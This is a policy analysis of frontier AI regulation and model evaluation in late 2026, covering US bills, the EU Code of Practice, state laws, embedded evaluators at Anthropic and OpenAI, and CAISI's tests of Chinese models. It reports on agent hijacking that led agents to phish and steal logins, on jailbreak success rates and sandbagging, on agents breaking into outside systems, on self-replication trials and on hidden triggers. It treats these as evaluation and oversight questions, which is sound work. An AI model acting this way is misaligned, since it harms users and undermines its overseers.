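By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, which the publication Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. They differ in what happens before the government would block a model.

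The revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

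The choice between giving a regulator the power to block releases and requiring its approval matters most when a test is inconclusive, as many are. If the regulator can only block, the developer may release the model unless officials find enough evidence to act, whereas a developer that needs approval must wait until officials are satisfied. Anthropic's planning trial for Claude Opus 4, for example, was too small to settle whether the model needed stronger safeguards. A regulator that could only block would have struggled to justify blocking the release on that evidence, while one with the power of approval could have asked for a larger trial.

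Requiring approval also makes developers suffer from the regulator's delays, because a shortage of staff then holds up every release, including harmless ones. An understaffed regulator that can only block releases will instead let models through untested.

Evaluators inside a company could act earlier than either. They could see results during training and examine models that the company uses internally but never releases, which a rule about releases would miss. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. At the UK AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete would grow about fourteenfold in that time, so the evaluators would start with models very different from the ones the drafters had in mind.

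None of these powers requires publication. A regulator could block a model without disclosing its reasons, or publish a worrying result without acting on it. A law therefore needs a separate clause requiring publication, with exceptions for details that would help an attacker.

### Voluntary or mandatory testing

Supporters of voluntary testing can point to its speed. CAISI gained access to three more companies' models within a month of the Mythos announcement, while Congress, according to Duball, was at an impasse. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, said that the principles in an earlier congressional report on AI had become obsolete as the technology changed, and a law that fixed particular tests might become obsolete too. Trump argued that outsiders would find it very hard to examine such complex models. That is a reason to want developers' help, but a weak reason to do without outside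 tests, since CAISI and the UK AISI have examined many of these models. Companies also sometimes restrain themselves. The day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, Rugaber and colleagues report.

The argument about China is harder to assess. A delay of 90 days could matter if Chinese models are only a few months behind. But the June order concerned access before a release to partners, and a developer can keep improving a model while officials test it. Part of the disadvantage of waiting also comes from domestic competition, because a company that gives the government 30 days loses time to any American rival that gives none. A rule that applied to both would remove that part.

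The best argument for a mandatory rule is that voluntary access can end when the government needs it most. Reports in September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic might withhold new models from the UK AISI showed how quickly a testing institute's access can become uncertain. A developer has more reason to refuse a test when its model is alarming, so the models that officials see may be less dangerous than the ones they don't. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the recent hacking incidents made it unwise to put so much faith in self-policing. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center called for legal liability and regulation instead. According to Duball, the New York Times had just reported that OpenAI ignored staff warnings about security months before one of those incidents.

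Mandatory approval needs more evidence than mandatory access, however. A duty to hand over a model and its test results is justified if officials learn something useful from them, and the tests of Mythos Preview and its successors have shown that they do. A duty to wait for approval also needs a threshold that developers can understand and tests reliable enough to defend when a company challenges the result. The United States has a threshold for hacking, but it is classified. That is tolerable while developers take part by choice, but if a company were refused permission to sell its product, the company and probably a court would want to know which test it had failed.

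## Evaluation as a legal duty in the European Union and in US states

A developer can legally refuse an American federal test, but the European Union has required developers by law to test their most capable models since August 2, 2025. The European Commission has had the power to fine developers that fail to do so since August 2, 2026. California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier AI, but these mostly govern what a company publishes and reports. A law can require a company to publish a safety framework, test its models, or allow an outside audit, and a company can do any one of these without the others.

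### What the EU requires

The EU AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose AI to models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. The developer must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act does not specify which tests to run or which results should prevent a release.

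Those details are in the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, while others must show this another way. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

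Under the Safety and Security chapter, a developer first writes a framework and then follows the same steps for each model. It identifies the risks, which always include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It evaluates the model and combines the results with threat scenarios to estimate how likely and how severe the harm could be. It then compares this estimate with risk levels it set in advance, leaving a margin for error. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must add safeguards or restrict, delay or withdraw the model. Finally, it sends the test results and its argument for release to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

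Developers choose their own acceptable levels of risk, so two developers with the same test results could reach different decisions and both follow the Code. But each has to explain its decision to the AI Office, which can question it. Developers must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or they searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The public sees much less than the AI Office does, because developers have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where this helps to assess or reduce the risk.

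The AI Office can demand documents, examine a model directly (including its source code) and appoint outside experts to examine it. The Commission can require a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In December 2026 the enforcement powers had been in force for only four months, and the Commission must send a company its preliminary findings and hear its reply before fining it.

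### The three state laws

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European figure. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. A company that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

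New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the state has already opened registration for large developers. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), the act also covers companies with revenue above $500 million and requires them to publish frameworks, but gives them only 72 hours to report a critical incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them, which could make a practical difference because someone in government will have the job of reading what companies file.

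Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. In California and New York, companies prepare what they publish and officials can investigate suspected violations, whereas Illinois will require an outside auditor to check the company every year, even if no one suspects a problem.

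An audit against the company's own framework would have the same weakness as the audits in the White House accord, because the company would set its own standard. A company can likewise meet a duty to test with weak elicitation unless the law or a regulator sets a standard for the testing. The EU comes closest to setting one, because its Code calls for state-of-the-art elicitation and specifies some of the conditions evaluators need, including time.

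The penalties also differ. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European fine would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation. The state fines are too small to change a large company's decision about a release, so their effect will come mostly from bad publicity and from lawsuits that cite the violation.

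### What evaluators can conclude with different access

An outside evaluator may have the legal right to test a model but too little access to learn much from it. The Code provides for evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term in much detail. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access and matches them to the standards in the Code.

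At the first level, evaluators send the model requests and read its answers. They should also get the model's written reasoning, a version without safety training, the ability to switch off filters, and basic information about the model's training and safeguards. This access is enough to find obvious weaknesses and to show that a model can do something dangerous. If the evaluators find nothing, they can offer only basic assurance, because the result depends on which prompts they tried. Charnock and colleagues consider this level suitable for minor updates and low-risk models.

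The second level lets evaluators train the model further on their own data, which is a better way to find the limits of its capabilities. They can also see the probability the model gives to each possible next token. Suppose a model would agree to a harmful request one time in a hundred. Someone who tries the request ten times has about a 90% chance of seeing only refusals. If the model's first word shows whether it will agree, an evaluator who can see the probabilities may find the 1% on the first try. Evaluators at this level also learn how the company ran its own tests, so they can judge whether a low score came from the model's lack of capability or from inadequate testing.

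The third level gives evaluators full access to the model's internal calculations, along with the company's complete test reports and transcripts. They can look for signs that a model is deliberately underperforming, which its answers alone may not reveal. On open-weight models, such methods have uncovered harmful behaviour that ordinary questioning missed. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluators who had tried these methods on a closed model. Even with this access, evaluators can't prove that a model is safe, but they can rule out more of the other explanations for a reassuring result.

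Companies have reasons to be careful, since the probabilities can reveal details of a model's design and evaluators who work for several companies may carry ideas from one to another. A leaked list of weaknesses in a filter would also help attackers. Charnock and colleagues reply that companies can keep the model on their own servers, limit and log what evaluators do, and use confidentiality agreements, as other industries do. They think the second level is "clearly within reach" for developers today.

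They are less clear about time. They describe evaluators at the first level as having too little time to design new tests, yet their summary gives those evaluators at least 20 business days, the same minimum as at the second level. The 20 days come from the Code, which treats that period as appropriate for most evaluations. In practice, Apollo Research and the UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in September 2025, so the shortage of time was a more basic problem than the choice between levels.

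### Why evaluators moved inside the companies

All three levels concern access to a model, but some risks depend on how a company uses its models internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. A company may also run a model on its own systems for months before releasing it. Outsiders need to see training records, monitoring systems and the rules for employees to assess such risks.

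GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper by Charnock and others, recommends that developers give outside evaluators access like an employee's. It calls for continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every three months, and a clear procedure for raising serious concerns. By then, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had promised such access, though no law required them to. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman made his promise after details of the Hugging Face attack had alarmed the field.

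### METR at Anthropic

On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work with employee-like access. The company was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic said it aimed to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Six METR staff moved into its offices. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) stressed that Anthropic could not veto METR's reports, while *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) emphasised that the company could require METR to remove certain sensitive findings.

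The first results came three weeks later and showed why both terms mattered. METR had examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what kind of support is missing.

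METR also disagreed with Anthropic on some points. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone who read only Anthropic's report would not have learned that an informed outsider disagreed. In May, METR (2026) had found that the same section of an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

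Deeper access seems to have come with more redaction. Earlier in 2026, METR studied the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. The comparison is loose because the two assessments covered different questions, but evaluators who see more trade secrets will usually have more to leave out.

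Redaction affects legislators as well as the public. On November 27, Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about the basis for the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 and declined to give the committee the full report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing. White also confirmed METR's main finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR thought, with substantial uncertainty, that AI's contribution to research accounted for most of the increase.

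Anthropic's concern about competitors is reasonable, and publishing a method for speeding up AI research could make the problem worse. But that does not explain why a committee could not read the evidence in confidence. The committee asked for the documents and the company refused, whereas the AI Office can demand documents from a developer under the AI Act.

### Four evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own programme on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The evaluators are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies how models behave) and Goodfire (a company that analyses models' internal workings). They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. In September, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wanted time to fix problems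 before evaluators disclosed them. Such a delay is harder to justify for a finding about the company's own conduct than for an unfixed security flaw.

The terms vary between evaluators. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the agreements, which differ from METR's at Anthropic as follows:

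| Evaluator | Subject | Length | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments, including AI's effect on the pace of research | No end date announced | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone would notice | Four months | OpenAI can request redactions; what employees say needs its formal confirmation or independent proof |
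| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December | OpenAI can request redactions; no results about models it uses only internally |

Apollo may not publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI also cannot demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. These terms make it harder to hide a bad result completely, though readers may learn only that a problem exists, not how serious it is.

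The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a bigger restriction, since much of the case for embedding evaluators was that internal use is risky. Transluce will examine at least one such model and give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the company's overseers will see them even if the public doesn't. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, and says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

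Critics told NPR that the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI to start it, but agreed that it did not fulfil the promise.

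For some purposes, the access is still better than anything outsiders had before. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including versions of the model from different points in training. Goodfire will examine the model's internals, which Charnock and colleagues, as of January, had not seen outsiders do on a closed model, though it will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. But the programme largely covers propensity and monitoring. It will produce little evidence of how much the models could help someone build a weapon, so it can't replace the dangerous-capability evaluations that the EU requires.

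### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9, five weeks before it announced the programme, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI said an investigation found that the researchers had broken policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was the manner of communication with METR, and he responded that talking to METR was the job.

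The two accounts may describe the same messages. An employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still send it something that company policy forbids, and a company can use such a policy to punish employees for speaking openly. Finding out which happened would require seeing the messages and the policy.

Whoever is right, the dismissals could make evaluators' work harder. Von Arx values interviews with employees because they "help you find your blind spots", and employees are less likely to volunteer information if they think they could be fired for it. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety. Employees on the approved lists in the November programme know that they are allowed to talk to the evaluator, but the lists also let OpenAI choose who those employees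 are.

California's SB 53 protects employees who work on catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. That list does not include private evaluators such as METR. If legislators want embedded evaluators to serve as a check on companies, they could extend the protection to reports made to those evaluators, limited to information within the scope of an agreed assessment.

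### Whether legal duties improve the tests

The frameworks that these laws rely on started out weak. Stelling and colleagues graded twelve of them on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in AI and older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would score 54%. Legislators could therefore require about three times the median score using only practices that at least one company has already promised.

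The gap was largest in governance, where combining the best practices would score 75% but the median score was 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. In risk analysis and evaluation, the part closest to testing, combining the best practices would still score only 39%. An audit law such as Illinois's could improve governance fairly quickly by making companies copy what others already do. Better tests will also require new methods, which a law alone cannot provide.

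These grades can't show whether legal duties work. They measure what companies promised on paper, and the detail in a company's framework may not reflect how well it tests its models. The companies also wrote their frameworks in response to the voluntary Seoul commitments, before SB 53 took effect. The grades are most useful as a baseline. If someone graded the same companies again in 2028, and those covered by the laws had improved more than the others, that would be some evidence that the laws had helped.

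A duty to publish frameworks could do harm by giving companies a reason to promise less. California can fine a developer for violating its own framework, but a developer that promises only to consider a step does not violate the framework by deciding against it. Stelling and colleagues note that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps, including a pause in development, and that some companies weakened their commitments over time without a clear explanation. Publication also discourages companies from weakening their promises, because outsiders can more easily notice the change. The fine is small enough that embarrassment may matter more to companies.

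A duty that specifies test conditions avoids this problem, because the company cannot write the standard itself. The Code's 20 business days is one such condition. When Apollo Research and the UK AISI got less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic had already signed the Code, but the Commission could not yet impose fines. The rule alone evidently did not get them more time. The Commission can now enforce it, and the time outside evaluators get with the next major models will be an early, easily checked sign of whether enforcement makes a difference.

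## American tests of Chinese models and the US–China talks on AI risk

Most developers of the leading Chinese models let people download them, so anyone can test these models, whereas METR and Apollo Research needed permission to work inside Anthropic and OpenAI. CAISI has published evaluations of Chinese models since September 2025. A year after the first, President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a dialogue on AI risk, which American officials expect to cover how to test models before release.

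### What CAISI tested

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. That September, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones: Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss. It used 19 benchmarks, some of them private. The best American model solved over 20% more hacking and software engineering tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

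CAISI also tested the models' safeguards. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants malicious instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for a user. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely to follow the planted instructions than agents built on leading American models. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

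CAISI has continued to test newer models. In November 2025 it rated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking as the most capable Chinese model at its release. CAISI (2026) reported on DeepSeek V4 Pro in May. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covered a model from Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI. Later that month, UK AISI and CAISI reported on a joint test in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

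| Model and date of report | Findings about danger | Findings about quality and cost |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (September 2025) | Weaker than the best US model at hacking; much easier to jailbreak | Behind the best US model on almost every benchmark; one comparable US model cost 35% less |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) | About 32% on hard capture-the-flag tasks, against 71% for GPT-5.5 | About eight months behind overall; cheaper than a comparable US model on five of seven benchmarks |
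| GLM-5.2 (July 2026) | Similar to Opus 4.6, from February, at hacking; never refused to develop attacks as an agent | Similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Averaged 17 of 32 steps on The Last Ones, against 28.5 for the best US models; safeguards did not stop it | None, because the test covered only hacking |

The two institutes published their Kimi K3 results a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before Moonshot's deadline for making it available to download. Until they could download it, their testing depended on how the model was hosted, and they could run only a selection of tests. One benchmark used 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never produced an attack that let it run code of its choice, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so for an average of 20 flaws. Kimi K3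 finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

### Which findings concern danger

A government worried about serious harm needs to know how well a model can hack and whether it will help an attacker. Agent hijacking is a different problem, because the main victim is the company or person using the agent. In its 2025 report, CAISI also counted how often models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, and found that DeepSeek's answers contained four times as many as the American models' answers. Officials may reasonably want to know this about a popular product, but it is irrelevant to whether the product can help someone build a weapon.

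The biology results are evidence of weak safeguards and do not measure uplift. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models did, but CAISI did not check whether the answers were accurate. A model that confidently described a useless procedure would have done as badly on the test as one that described a working procedure.

CAISI's safeguard tests also compared models under different conditions. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai may add to its online service, and compared it with American products as the public gets them, filters included. This could be unfair to Z.ai as a seller of AI services, but it fairly reflects what an attacker faces, since an attacker would download the model too. The attacker could also remove the refusals with further training. Even a perfect refusal score would therefore offer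 little protection, which is why capability matters most for an open-weight model.

GLM-5.2's refusals also depended on how testers phrased a request. The model declined most of 30 openly malicious requests, but it never refused when CAISI had it develop attacks on ten real flaws without stating a malicious purpose.

### Safety and competition

The US government openly uses these evaluations to support American competition as well as safety. When CAISI published the first report, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous and shortsighted. CAISI's tasks include assessing the state of international competition, the adoption of foreign systems, security vulnerabilities and foreign influence. It justified its concern about DeepSeek by citing risks to developers, consumers and national security, as well as downloads that had grown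 nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

The two purposes can conflict, because a low hacking score is a weakness in a product comparison but a good result in an assessment of danger. In the GLM-5.2 report, Claude Mythos Preview scored 57% on the benchmark of browser flaws and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. Judged by capability, the most dangerous models in CAISI's tables are American, although their developers control who can use them and the Chinese developers have given up that control.

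There is little sign that competition distorted the measurements. CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was usually cheaper than its American counterpart, and that GLM-5.2 withstood all 31 publicly known hijacking attacks. It chose its benchmarks for V4 Pro before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. On DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks, V4 Pro scored about as well as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's it scored about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. Both the developer and a rival government have a motive to choose tests that favor their own side, so CAISI's advance commitment makes its figure more credible than DeepSeek's.

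The stronger complaint is about what the government publishes. CAISI released its GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 reports in July despite the reported instruction to stop publishing, but the government's new hacking benchmarks are classified. If this continues, the public record will contain detailed accounts of Chinese models' weaknesses and much less about American ones. A Chinese official could fairly regard that as advocacy, even if all the numbers are correct.

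Some American politicians think the tests understate the danger. In a November 2026 report, the Republican chairs of two House committees argue that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). This is possible, since a model could behave well until it encounters a rare trigger. But the same is true of any model whose training outsiders can't inspect, and part of the report's evidence is in a classified annex.

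### How far open-weight models trail

CAISI's estimate of eight months for V4 Pro comes from a method used in educational testing. CAISI treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and assumes that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores, then puts the abilities on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were about 14 times as high. It would solve about 93% of the tasks on which V4 Pro had a 50% chance. CAISI gave equal weight to five subjects, only one of which was hacking, so the eight-month figure mostly reflects general ability.

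*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AISI, looked only at hacking. On 70 self-contained tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. From these comparisons, AISI estimates that the best open models trail the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025.

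The estimate is based on two recent models, and AISI made no special effort to elicit their best performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. It was also made before any open model could match Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, which were unusually large advances. In an early result after the estimate, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones, close to the 16 completed by Opus 4.6, a model about five months older. Kimi K3 was still well short of Mythos Preview.

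The lag limits how long governments have to act on a test of a closed model. While only closed models have a dangerous skill, their developers can restrict access, watch for misuse and ban users. Once people can download a model with the same skill, nobody can withdraw it, and attackers can run it unmonitored on private computers. A worrying result from a closed model therefore indicates what attackers may be able to do a few months later. Testing the model and deciding how to respond take up some of that time. Four months is long enough for most organisations to install security updates, but too short to replace old equipment in a hospital or pass a law.

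Open models are also cheaper to run. AISI put the cost of one full attempt at a cyber range at about $85 for Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus, although V4 Pro got less far in each.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued that this progress undermines attempts to limit hacking ability to trusted users by restricting closed models. But a restriction still gives defenders some time. Kimi K3 could not use any of the 41 browser flaws to run code of its choice, which suggests that the strongest attack skills were still not freely available in July. A more obvious gap in American policy is that the White House's voluntary framework so far does not cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety,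 it didn't*.

Chinese state media describe the gap differently. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. Such figures depend on which tests are used. In CAISI's tables, GLM-5.2 was within two percentage points of the best model on a mathematics contest where every model scored almost perfectly, but 36 points behind on the browser flaws.

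### How Chinese institutions test

China requires companies to register generative AI services before offering them to the public. The registration tests mostly cover prohibited content, including political content, so a model that passes them may still be good at hacking. China has no single counterpart to CAISI or the UK AISI, and most of the published Chinese work on dangerous capabilities comes from research institutes.

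The fullest example is *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published in July 2025. Its researchers tested Chinese and Western models in seven areas, including hacking, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. For each area they set a yellow line as an early warning and a red line at which a developer should suspend development or release. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking. For biology and chemistry, the researchers could not rule out that most of the models had crossed the yellow line. Anthropic and OpenAI reached similar conclusions about their own models that year. Some Chinese findings have been more alarming. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University reported that two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, had copied themselves on the computer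 they were running on in 50% and 90% of trials respectively. The researchers had given the models suitable tools and told them to do it, so the experiment measured the models' ability to copy themselves rather than their tendency to do so.

Chinese companies have also made voluntary safety commitments. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) mentions a set that a think tank under China's industry ministry collected from leading developers. Seventeen companies signed in the first round. Z.ai had promised at Seoul to publish a framework with risk thresholds, but according to CAISI, it released GLM-5.2 without reporting any results of its own on hacking benchmarks or safeguards. Other governments learned about the model's hacking ability from British and American testers.

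Chinese scientists helped write the Singapore Consensus, but China is outside the Network, so the US and Chinese governments have to arrange any exchange directly.

### The talks of 2026

American and Chinese leaders first discussed AI at a summit in 2023, and officials held talks on AI alone in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

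Trump and Xi held the second of their three 2026 meetings at the White House on September 24. In the official Chinese account, Yicai's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should each develop their strengths instead of guarding against each other. He also called for them to work together to prevent misuse of AI, and to keep the technology under human control. Two days later, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that the countries would establish a communication channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November.

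The White House gave much the same account but called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed to use that term. Xinhua's announcement refers only to artificial intelligence. At the summit, the two countries agreed to talk and to warn each other, but they announced no rules on testing or limiting models. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

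Bessent gave more detail in New York on November 10. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two sides would use the dialogue to share testing methods, reduce risks and avoid misunderstandings. In the prepared text, Bessent expected them to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This was the clearest sign yet that dangerous-capability evaluations might become part of the talks. But the aim is modest, because a government can exchange best practices without disclosing any test results.

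The alert channel was further along but still vague. A week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A threshold matters because a government that reports that a model has escaped its developer's control also reveals that its companies have such a model and failed to contain it. If each side decides for itself what counts as serious, it will be tempted to stay silent about the worst cases. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries could begin by agreeing on a definition of an AI incident.

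Xi promoted cooperation on AI again before the third meeting, in Shenzhen on November 19 (Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*). The leaders were friendly in public but had not settled their disputes over AI chips and export controls, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Trump said at the same gathering that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

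BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a more substantial result, an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. The site is a news aggregator and does not explain what the guardrails are, so the claim needs better evidence. Bessent gave a firmer account on November 20. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This extends the 2024 principle on nuclear weapons to other military decisions, but it concerns how armed forces use AI and doesn't require anyone to test a model.

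### Whether tests or incidents brought them to the table

The wording of the September agreement suggests that incidents mattered more than test results. The leaders created a channel for incidents, and their announcement did not mention tests. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Testing came up later, and only as a topic that Bessent expected to discuss.

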